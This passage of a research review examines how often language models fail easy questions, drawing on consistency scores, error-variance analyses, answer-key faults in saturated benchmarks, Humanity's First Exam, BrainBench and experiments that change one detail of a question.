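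The researchers took 732 easy problems from existing tests: 164 in programming, 270 in following instructions and 298 in school mathematics. GPT-4 drafted harder versions, and human annotators chose and corrected them. Each harder version had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy problem, plus more.

Their consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy problem, given that it has solved the hard one. Let P(aᵢ) be the model's chance of solving the easy problem in pair *i* and P(bᵢ) its chance of solving the hard one, both estimated from repeated attempts. Then, adding over all pairs:

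consistency score = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

This is the model's average accuracy on the easy problems, with more weight on those whose paired hard problems it can solve. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score of the 19 models, 92.2%. The last column below can be calculated from the hard accuracy and the consistency score.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Hard accuracy | Easy accuracy | Consistency score | Hard one right, easy one wrong |
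|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% | 9.6% of pairs |
| Instruction following | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% | 6.1% of pairs |
| Mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 3.0% of pairs |

So the reversal did occur, but only in a minority of pairs. In mathematics, where the easy problems were three-step school exercises, it happened in about one pair in 33. It was most common in code, but the easy problems there were easy only relative to their partners, since they asked for short computer programs that most people could not write.

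The consistency score was higher than the plain easy accuracy for every model, so success on a hard problem was some evidence of success on the easy one. For GPT-4 Turbo, the evidence was often weak. Its chance of failing an easy problem was 15.8% overall and 8.2% when it had solved the harder partner in instruction following, but the drop was only from 14.5% to 11.9% in code and from 3.8% to 3.2% in mathematics. If its skills built on one another as people's do, the failure rate after solving the hard problem should be close to zero. Yang and colleagues assume that people would score 100% apart from carelessness, but they didn't test any people, and carelessness could easily account for a failure rate of a few per cent.

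They also compared each model's consistency score with the range its accuracy would allow. In code, a model with GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy would score 85.5% if its success on the hard problem were unrelated to its success on the easy one. It would score about 93.0% if its chance of success were higher on every easy problem than on the paired hard one by the same fixed margin. GPT-4 Turbo scored 88.1%, about a third of the way up that range. Llama 2 70B Chat, a much weaker model, scored only 74.7% but was four fifths of the way up its own range. This resembles the loss of concordance in the *Nature* study, since the stronger model failed less but its remaining failures followed difficulty less closely.

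The researchers read GPT-4's wrong answers to easy math problems and found ordinary mistakes. In one case, it reached the right answer but then added an extra step because the problem included an unnecessary detail. In another, it correctly stated that it should use Tuesday's dancing time but then used Thursday's. In other cases, it misread the question, started counting from day 1 instead of day 0, or made an arithmetic error.

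Leaked test questions may have inflated the scores. The easy problems were public, and OpenAI had reported finding 25% of the programming ones in GPT-4's training data. A model that has memorised the easy problems will appear more consistent than it is.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on sets of 2,500 mathematics problems with different shares of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, although a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy did better than hard problems alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that hard training material crowds out simple skills. This experiment is evidence that hard material does not do so by itself, but it is too small to settle what happens when a company trains a large model.

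### Whether the same error comes back

Like any average, a consistency score does not show whether a model's errors are random or fixed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two in work for a research programme at Anthropic. In most of their experiments they put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

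Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For example, suppose that the correct option in a multiple-choice question is A. A model that always picks B has an incoherence of 0. Another model picks A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% of the time each. Measured with squared distances, its error is 0.60, of which 0.12 is bias² and 0.48 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.8. (The paper's main results use a measure based on logarithms, but squared distances gave a similar picture.)

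The researchers studied the effect of model size using Qwen3, a family of reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning, so the researchers treated length as a sign of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error incoherence also fell with model size on easy questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

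This happened because bias fell at about the same rate in all groups as models grew, while variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones. Suppose that bias² and variance both start at 10 and that a larger model halves bias² to 5. If variance drops to 2, as it might on easy questions, incoherence falls from 50% to 29%. If variance drops only to 8, as it might on hard ones, incoherence rises to 62%, even though the total error is smaller.

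Hard questions take more steps, and Hägele and colleagues suggest that random deviations accumulate over a long chain of steps unless the model corrects them. They did not test this mechanism directly, but some of their results support it. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a question, its errors were more incoherent, even though its accuracy was about the same. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues are more cautious about model size, describing its relationship with incoherence as inconsistent. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

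The larger models were "more consistent" on easy questions and made fewer errors, but a greater share of their remaining error was bias, which recurs when the user asks again. Consistency is a poor sign of truth on hard tasks too. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that when AI agents took the same actions every time on a hard task, they were wrong in 52 of 61 cases. A high error rate was to be expected, because the paper counts a task as hard if fewer than 40% of all attempts succeeded.

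In both the Qwen3 experiment and the *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues, performance improved fastest on the hardest questions. The Qwen3 models also improved steadily on the easy ones, where the *Nature* study found no clear gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. These results may not conflict, because "easy" in the Qwen3 experiment means that a model needed little reasoning. A question that any person could answer at once counts as hard if a model reasons about it at length. The experiment therefore cannot show whether models fail on questions that people find easy, which is the kind of failure that makes people distrust a model, and it does not refute the earlier finding.

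### Reasoning models since 2025

In newer studies, reasoning models still tend to go wrong on the questions that people find hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 questions about finding the best explanation. The share of models that answered a question correctly had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who did. People were right 48.7% of the time on questions that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on questions that at least three quarters of the models got right.

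Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) moved from a single scale of difficulty to 18 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They had a language model rate 16,108 test items from 0 to 5 and above on each kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. They then ran 15 models on the items, including OpenAI's o1 and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. The models succeeded less often as the demands rose. A simple statistical program used the ratings to predict which items a model would get right. Given one item that o1 got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 85% of the time.

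An overall score can't predict results on individual questions in this way. But the program predicted less accurately on benchmarks it had not seen, especially for reasoning models. The ratings also describe only what a question demands, and nobody measured how many people would fail it.

The study that most closely repeats the original design uses real exam results. For *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) collected 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam and the percentage of students who got each one wrong. The percentages come from an educational broadcaster that gathers answers from a large share of the candidates, several hundred thousand people in all. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options so that models could not guess, and ran each model with and without extended reasoning.

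With reasoning on, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, GPT-5.1 93.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 87.6%, which is about 2, 23 and 42 errors. The researchers fitted a line to each model's error rate against the students' error rate. For every extra 10 percentage points of students who failed a question, the error rate rose by 0.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5.1 and 3.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's line had to be nearly flat because it made so few errors. The other two models erred more often on questions that students found hard, so GPT-5.1's error rate on the easier questions was probably below its overall 6.8%.

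Extended reasoning greatly raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, but it also made some right answers wrong. Among 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students had failed, Park and colleagues counted those that a model usually got right without extended reasoning and usually got wrong with it. They found 11 such questions (5.4%) for Qwen3-VL-32B, 7 (3.4%) for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 4 (2.0%) for GPT-OSS-120B. On one question, GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct answer, 4, after a short response, but answered 16 or 4√13 in all five attempts after several thousand tokens of working. For the two Qwen models, a separately trained version did the extended reasoning. When the researchers kept the same model and changed only the instructions, each Qwen model went from usually right to usually wrong on only 3 questions.

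Park and colleagues also argue that models with similar scores can fail at opposite ends of the difficulty scale. For each model, they measured how much reasoning reduced the share of questions on which the model did worse than the students. The reduction was 24.3 percentage points greater on hard questions than on easy ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 4.0 points greater on easy questions for Claude Sonnet 4. This supports the claim only in part, because it measures where reasoning helped and does not directly locate the errors that remained.

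Other tests show clearer reversals. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles whose answers are words that satisfy spelling rules. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while the models missed them over 92% of the time. Puzzle difficulty was also more similar between models than between any model and people, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reversed Yang and colleagues' method by making famous puzzles trivial. Reasoning models failed some of the trivial versions, even when they could solve problems that needed the same logic but were described differently.

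Reasoning has not clearly made models better at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on 20 datasets that included questions with missing information or false assumptions. Extra training in reasoning made models more accurate but worse at declining to answer. The *Nature* paper found a trade-off between avoidance and wrong answers on questions that had an answer, and this result extends the pattern to questions that have none. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) found that GPT models were among the least likely to abstain on multiple-choice tests. Six of the eight models that abstained least on the hardest test were GPT models.

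Even among current models, overall rank is a weak guide to which model will solve a given question. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) shows how ten models did on five picture puzzles. Of the two hardest, one was solved only by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranked seventh overall, and the other only by GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked fourth. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked above DeepSeek's model but missed both. Five selected examples can't show how often this happens, and either success could have been a lucky guess.

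The pattern that Zhou and colleagues described has therefore weakened but not disappeared. Reasoning models still do better on questions that people find easier, and the best of them now make few errors on school mathematics at any level, but several studies have found simple tasks on which they fail. The exam results don't show how common such failures are. The Korean broadcaster publishes error rates only for questions worth three or four points, which leaves out the generally easier two-point questions. Park and colleagues class questions as easy even when up to half of the students got them wrong. Measuring a model's error rate on questions that nearly everyone gets right requires tests made up only of such questions.

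## Tests made only of easy questions

Many older benchmarks consist of simple questions, but researchers have mostly retired them because leading models score so high. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is typical. By January 2025, leading models scored about 95% on it, and some companies no longer published their results. Many people blamed the remaining errors on the test itself, since some questions made no sense and some answers in the key were wrong. If that explained every error, 95% would be as good as a perfect score.

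### Faults in the answer key

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this explanation on 15 saturated benchmarks. Six covered mathematics, from one-step sums to high-school problems, and the rest covered logic, tables, reading, common sense and pictures. The researchers gave several leading models 3,662 questions, using all of some tests and random samples of others. They inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. If only the key was wrong, they corrected it, and if the question was faulty, they removed it. They then counted the models' errors on the 3,000 remaining questions.

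Some of the faults were obvious. One GSM8K problem begins with ten cattle stalls and then divides new cows among twenty stalls. A question in another test is whether a baby in a photograph is wearing socks, which nobody can tell from the photograph. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, deliberately includes questions that the passage cannot answer. Workers sometimes wrote these by altering a sensible question, with results such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

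These are the counts for five of the benchmarks. The last two columns give the average number of errors per model.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions checked | Questions removed | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic stories | 300 | 27 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 300 | 26 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Questions about a passage | 250 | 86 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
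| Winograd | What a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Logical Deduction | Putting objects in order from clues | 200 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

On eight of the 14 text benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the errors. They caused 48% on GSM8K and only 10% on Winograd. Logical Deduction had no faulty questions because a computer program had generated them. The picture benchmark, VQA v2.0, lost 352 of its 600 questions, but the researchers left it out of this comparison because its original questions did not all have exactly one correct answer.

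So the common view was right about a large share of the errors, but not all of them. On GSM8K, the average error rate fell from 3.4% before the check to 1.9% after it.

The GSM8K figures also show that a model can still get the mark on a faulty question, so faults in a test can hide a model's errors as well as add false ones. The researchers removed 26 questions and corrected the key for one more, so 9% of the sample was faulty. But the average model lost only about five marks on those 27 questions, so it gave the answer in the key to most of them. It may have guessed what the writer meant, or the question and its answer may have been in its training data.

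Nobody inspected a question if every model's answer matched the key, even if the key was wrong, so the counts of faulty questions are minimums. The inspectors also had to judge whether a question was ambiguous, and a lenient inspector could excuse a real error. Some evidence suggests they judged well. Vendrow and colleagues compared their decisions on 100 of the high-school mathematics questions with those of a separate project in which 14 experts had reviewed the same material. The two disagreed on one question, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

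### The errors that remained

The results cover 24 combinations of model and setting, all from January 2025 or earlier. Each made at least one error on the cleaned version of GSM8K and at least three on Winograd. The best overall, OpenAI's o1 with its reasoning set to high, made 13 errors on 2,752 text questions (0.5%) and 10 on 248 questions about pictures (4%).

In one of the Winograd questions, a person can't find a spoon and stirs their coffee with a pen. This turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model has to choose whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. The answer is the coffee, since a pen is supposed to be full of ink. Most of the models chose the pen, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

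The models did much better on problems that need a single arithmetic operation. On a set of 150, 19 of the 24 models made no errors. A model with a true error rate of about 2% could still answer all 150 correctly.

Doing well on one test did not reliably predict doing well on another. OpenAI's o3-mini made only one error on GSM8K, fewer than o1, but it got 35 of 164 questions wrong on SQuAD2.0, where o1 got five wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors on Winograd but made 21 on the high-school mathematics questions, where o1 made one.

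The researchers read the models' working and found two kinds of question that caused repeated failures. In the first, a passage describes two events and the model has to say which happened second. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that Russia's blocking of Azov came before the Treaty of Constantinople, then gave the blocking of Azov as its answer. When the researchers generated more questions of this form, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small each failed more than 85% of them, while other models had no difficulty.

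The second kind involves division, such as working out how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students. The 4,422 students fill exactly 737 buses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the division correctly, then wrote that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. It made this mistake more often when the correct answer had few divisors, and 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number. The explanation would have been right if the division had left a remainder, so a reader who didn't check the arithmetic would probably have accepted it.

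Confident wrong answers on easy questions hardly affect an overall score, and if the test contains faulty questions, a tester has good reason to blame the answer key for these errors.

Vendrow and colleagues argue that the way researchers usually use benchmarks leaves such errors in place. Researchers introduce a test when models score below 50% on it and drop it when scores level off at 90–95%, so developers have little reason to fix the last few errors. They propose "platinum" benchmarks, with questions and answer keys clean enough that a model can score 100%, and want them to stay in use until models do so. Their own 15 benchmarks are a first attempt, but the questions come from public tests that have been online for years. Models have also improved a great deal since January 2025, so measuring the current ones requires new questions.

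### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote easy questions for Humanity's First Exam. They started with social media posts about elementary mistakes by newly released models, then added public lists of failures and elementary-level exams. From these sources they assembled 500 trial prompts, which they sorted into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, following a formatting rule or doing basic arithmetic. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each meant to test a single skill.

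The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the skills. Each family contains a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. In one prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

The main score is family pass^4, which extends pass^k from one prompt to a whole family of variants. According to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026), a model earns credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, four for each of the four prompts. A Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), also refers to 16 correct answers in a row. The testers collected six answers to each prompt, or 24 per family. With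 the usual way of estimating success on four attempts from six, a single wrong answer would reduce the model's credit for that family from 1 to one third.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both measures, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Faisal lists a family pass^4 of 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

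On a single attempt at a single prompt, GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong 2.2% of the time, or about once in 45. It gave at least one wrong answer out of 16 in 7.6% of families. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misreads the 7.6% figure and concludes that the best model gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong.

The two scores together also show that GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in a small number of families. If the errors fell at random, the model would get all 16 answers right in only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families, but it did so in 92.4%. A family has 0.35 errors on average, and only 7.6% of families have any, so a family with errors has between four and five on average. The model might be failing one variant every time, or it might be failing all four variants occasionally. Asking again would help a user notice the error only in the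 second case.

The top five models all reached 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the "Family Reliability Gap", which ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. They present family pass@4 as the ceiling of what a model can do and family pass^4 as the floor. But if one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, the ceiling is a weak test of ability. A model that guessed, with a one-in-four chance of being right, would get at least one of 16 answers right 99% of the time. A model could also pass three variants every time and never solve the fourth. The gap alone therefore does not show that a model has a skill and applies it unevenly.

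### Errors in reading pictures

Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. These included mistakes about position, direction or path, which made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, which made up another 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%. Models can misread pictures only in these prompts, so they must have made at least 1.95 times as many errors per picture prompt as per text prompt. The overall score therefore probably overstates the risk for people who use a chatbot only for text and understates it for people who use one to read photographs or diagrams.

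More reasoning did not solve the problem. Kelly and colleagues found that it helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that the model reasons in text about what it has already taken from the image. If it has counted five mugs when there are four, longer reasoning still starts from the wrong number. With a word problem, the model can reread the exact words.

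The models answered without searching the web or running code. Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single questions and answers so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. That makes the comparison between models fairer, but a commercial chatbot may be able to enlarge part of an image or count letters with a short program, which could lower its error rate.

### How people did on the same questions

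People made mistakes too. According to Faisal, at least three of four independent raters answered each seed in the final exam correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average comes from the same ratings, about 37% of the seeds had one wrong answer among the four.

These questions are easy by the usual definition, since most people get them right. But the top five models all did better than the raters on single attempts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also did better than the raters could have done on the stricter measure. It passed 92.4% of the families, while the raters could have passed at most 90.8%, because passing a family requires getting its seed right and they answered 90.8% of the seeds correctly.

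This weakens the claim that the exam contains only failures no person would make, but it does not show that people and the model make the same kind of error. A rater who miscounts the mugs has probably looked too quickly and would notice the mistake on a second look. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in a few families, which suggests that this kind of haste explains little of its failure rate. To compare the two properly, a researcher would have to give people all four variants several times and check whether their errors also recur in the same families.

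The ranking near the top is uncertain because there are only 136 families. If each family counts as either passed or failed, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The 11.9-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is unlikely to be due to chance, but a lead of two or three points could be. The published margins of error come from resampling whole families, so they account for the similarity of answers within a family.

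### Choosing questions because models fail them

The seeds are also a very unusual sample of easy questions. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate question to five models: GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite). Each model answered four times, and the researchers kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers then had to agree that the question was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd (which the researchers call "Shock Value"). This left 321 seeds.

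An invented example shows how much such a filter can change an error rate. Suppose there are 10,000 easy questions. Models always answer 9,800 of them correctly and fail each of the other 200 one time in five. On questions drawn at random from the whole collection, the models are wrong 0.4% of the time. The filter would remove all 9,800 questions that the models always answer correctly and keep about 198 of the other 200. On the resulting test, the same models would be wrong 20% of the time, 50 times the rate for the whole collection.

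The real exam is less extreme, partly because the filter also keeps questions that a model failed by bad luck. A question that models get wrong only 1% of the time has an 18% chance of producing an error in 20 answers, but models will usually answer it correctly in the exam. The top-ranked models are also newer than the five in the panel, and their developers may have fixed some of the older models' weaknesses. This helps explain how models can score 96% to 98% on a single attempt at questions chosen because models had failed them.

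The filter can also miss errors. A new model may have weaknesses that none of the five older models had, and nobody selected questions to find them. The exam probably overstates how often current models fail easy questions in general, but the true rate could still be higher than the exam's error rate.

The variants offer a partial check on the effect of luck, because the researchers applied the filter only to the seeds and then built the variants from them. If models failed the seeds much more often than the variants, many of the original failures would have been accidents or the result of one particular wording. Similar error rates would mean that the filter had found types of question that are difficult for models, but would not show how often people ask such questions.

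Kelly and colleagues instead wanted to find elementary tasks on which leading models are inconsistent, and to compare the models on those tasks. They began by discarding questions that every model always gets right, since those don't help compare the models. They argue that even rare inconsistency matters, because it leaves people unsure where they can use a model, and because automated or critical work requires high confidence that the model will not fail.

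In the invented example, a test of 136 questions drawn at random would produce about one error in every two runs, too few to separate a good model from a slightly worse one or to find out what they get wrong. Selecting questions that models tend to get wrong gives developers more failures to study. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% is a fair basis for comparing it with other models on these tasks, but because the questions were selected this way, the score is a poor estimate of its reliability on the simple questions that people ask every day.

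Rojas makes this mistake when he warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most tasks that have many steps, because the errors compound. At 97.8% accuracy per step, a model would fail most tasks only if they had at least 32 steps. That calculation assumes that errors are independent, but GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated. It also assumes that each step is as likely to cause an error as a question chosen because models had failed it.

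Choosing questions because models fail them will also complicate comparisons over time. Google has opened a public contest on Kaggle, its website for data competitions, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. The winning entries are likely to influence later versions of the exam. If the designers keep replacing questions that models have mastered with ones that models fail, scores may stay level while the models improve.

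The way questions were filtered partly explains both the low early scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* and the failures on Humanity's First Exam. To estimate how often models fail on easy questions in everyday use, a tester would need a random sample of the simple questions people really ask and an answer key checked with the care that Vendrow and colleagues took. The sample would need several thousand questions because the errors are rare.

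### BrainBench and the lack of a human baseline

The same selection problem affects *BrainBench*, a set of 100 short brainteasers that Tang published in March 2026. Tang collected reports of commonsense failures by language models and sorted them into 20 categories, with five questions in each. In one category, the obvious advice depends on the thing that has broken. For example, a person whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. Another category includes a variant of the well-known car-wash question, in which a person who needs to take a boat to a repair dock 100 metres away asks whether to walk or sail.

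Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered the questions, and another language model marked the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, with 80.3% of its answers correct. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, or 74.0% with extended thinking, and the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

Tang also reports consistency, the share of questions that a model got right on every attempt, which was 74.0% for the leading model. The paper reports ten attempts per question, but it lists 300 answers per model for 100 questions, or three per question. If errors were random, a model with 80.3% accuracy would have a consistency of about 52% over three attempts. The actual figure is much higher, so this model too tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent than GPT-5.4 with extended thinking (58.0% against 64.0%), although its accuracy of 74.3% was almost the same.

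Tang tested two models with and without extended thinking, which raised each model's overall accuracy by about three percentage points. Accuracy fell in some categories, and Tang suggests that the extra reasoning led the models to replace correct first answers with wrong ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the largest fall, 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics questions, amounts to only four answers out of 15.

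BrainBench also ranks the companies differently from Humanity's First Exam, Google's test. All four Claude models beat all four GPT models on BrainBench, while two OpenAI models lead Google's test, with Claude Fable 5.2 well behind them. The tests covered different generations of models, and most of Google's prompts include pictures, and BrainBench's do not. Still, which model is best at "easy questions" depends on which easy questions the test includes.

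On three of the 100 questions, no model ever gave the answer in the key, and on ten others every model was always correct. Tang treats the three as blind spots that the models share. They might be, but errors in the key could also explain the result, so Vendrow and colleagues would have inspected these questions by hand first.

Some of the published examples may have more than one defensible answer. A person whose home connection is down can still search on a phone, and a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail. Tang wrote the questions to be trivially easy for people and to have only one defensible answer, but acknowledges not having tested them formally on a group of people. Average accuracy on a Chinese translation was 64.0%, close to the 66.6% in English, so the failures do not depend on English phrasing. But an ambiguous question usually stays ambiguous in translation.

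## Experiments that change one detail of a question

A list of failed questions does not reveal why the models failed them. Tang's brainteasers differ from ordinary questions in subject, wording and logic all at once, and any of these could be the cause. To separate them, researchers write two versions of a question that differ in one feature, put both to the same model and compare:

effect of the change = accuracy on the altered versions − accuracy on the originals

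The original and altered questions require the same skill and cover the same subject, so if accuracy is lower on the altered questions, the changed detail caused the drop.

When a model answers a question correctly but fails an altered version, the intended change may not be the cause. The edit may have changed something else too. For example, replacing the numbers in a word problem with larger ones can make the arithmetic harder. The failure may also be due to chance. A model with an 80% chance of answering either version correctly will pass the original and fail the altered version 16% of the time, even if the change makes no difference. A single pair of questions is therefore weak evidence, so a good experiment uses many pairs.

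### Changed numbers in school problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied this design to GSM8K, the saturated set of school word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 variants, which made up 50 versions of a 100-question test.

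For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the 50 new tests. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names. In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. But even in 2024, the new names and numbers made a negligible difference to GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

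The researchers also pointed to the gap between each model's best and worst scores on the 50 tests, which was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance can produce gaps of that size. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically differ by about 18 points. Still, these models must have solved some versions of a problem and failed others that needed the same steps, because a model that always solved or always failed each template would have scored the same on all 50 tests.

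ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* criticised the weak statistics of many such evaluations. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then repeated the changed-numbers experiment with 20 of the original models, all of them small and openly available. Fifty variants of one template are not 50 independent questions, so their statistical model gives every template its own baseline:

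log-odds of a correct answer = template's baseline + a × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original) + b × number load

The number load is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. A question containing 5, 20 and 300 has a load of 0.70 + 1.30 + 2.48 = 4.48. Adding a digit to one of the numbers raises the load by about 1.

Without the last term, the difference between originals and variants was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues added the number load to the calculation, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

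They then changed the format of the worked examples that precede each question, to see which formats eliminated the drop. For phi-2, it disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer ran it to do the arithmetic, which points to weak arithmetic. For gemma-2b, it disappeared when the format included a list of the given quantities, which suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of them. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

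A non-significant result does not prove that the change had no effect, especially with only 100 templates. But the replication undermines the general claim about reasoning, because the same fall in accuracy had different causes in different models. Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest falls in accuracy.

### An irrelevant passage in economics problems

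Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested the effect of irrelevant text on much newer models. The test used 60 graduate problems in microeconomics, on subjects such as monopoly pricing and labour supply, each with one verifiable answer. Akimitsu made a second version of every problem by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. Half of the requests also asked for a complete explanation, which made four versions of each problem. The plan was for 38 models to answer every version five times, giving 45,600 answers, of which 45,402 were marked.

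The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% to about 46%, a loss of about one in five right answers. The statistical margin for the drop is about 8 to 18 points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points, and rose by 0.2 points for the other, Claude Sonnet 4. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points, but the passage lowered accuracy by about as much with the request as without it.

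Akimitsu also sorted the models by whether they reason before answering. The last column follows from the two accuracy figures.

| Type of model | Number of models | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage | Loss in points | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
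| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The losses in points are too similar to tell apart statistically, and Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection. However, the last column shows that the reasoning models lost a smaller share of their original accuracy. Neither column isolates the effect of reasoning, because the three groups contain different models. To isolate it, a researcher would have to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. The experiment does show that reasoning models don't simply ignore irrelevant text.

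The wrong answers looked much like right ones. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the models gave one 93.2% of the time without the passage and 92.4% of the time with it. The final answer followed from the written reasoning about equally often (85.9% and 84.6%), but the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9% when the passage was included. The models did not write more with the passage present, so a user could not have detected the errors from the length of the response. Akimitsu did not record whether the models hedged, so the experiment is better evidence that the wrong answers were fluent than that they were confident.

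In separate requests, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu divided the pairs of model and problem into four groups by the rating of the original version:

| Model's rating of the problem | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage | Loss in points | Pairs never solved without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter (1.0–4.0) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
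| Second quarter (4.2–6.5) | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| Third quarter (6.6–7.5) | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter (7.6–9.5) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The models' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted their accuracy on the original problems (correlation −0.185). The models could pick out the problems they were most likely to fail, but they did no better on the quarter they rated easiest than on the next easiest quarter.

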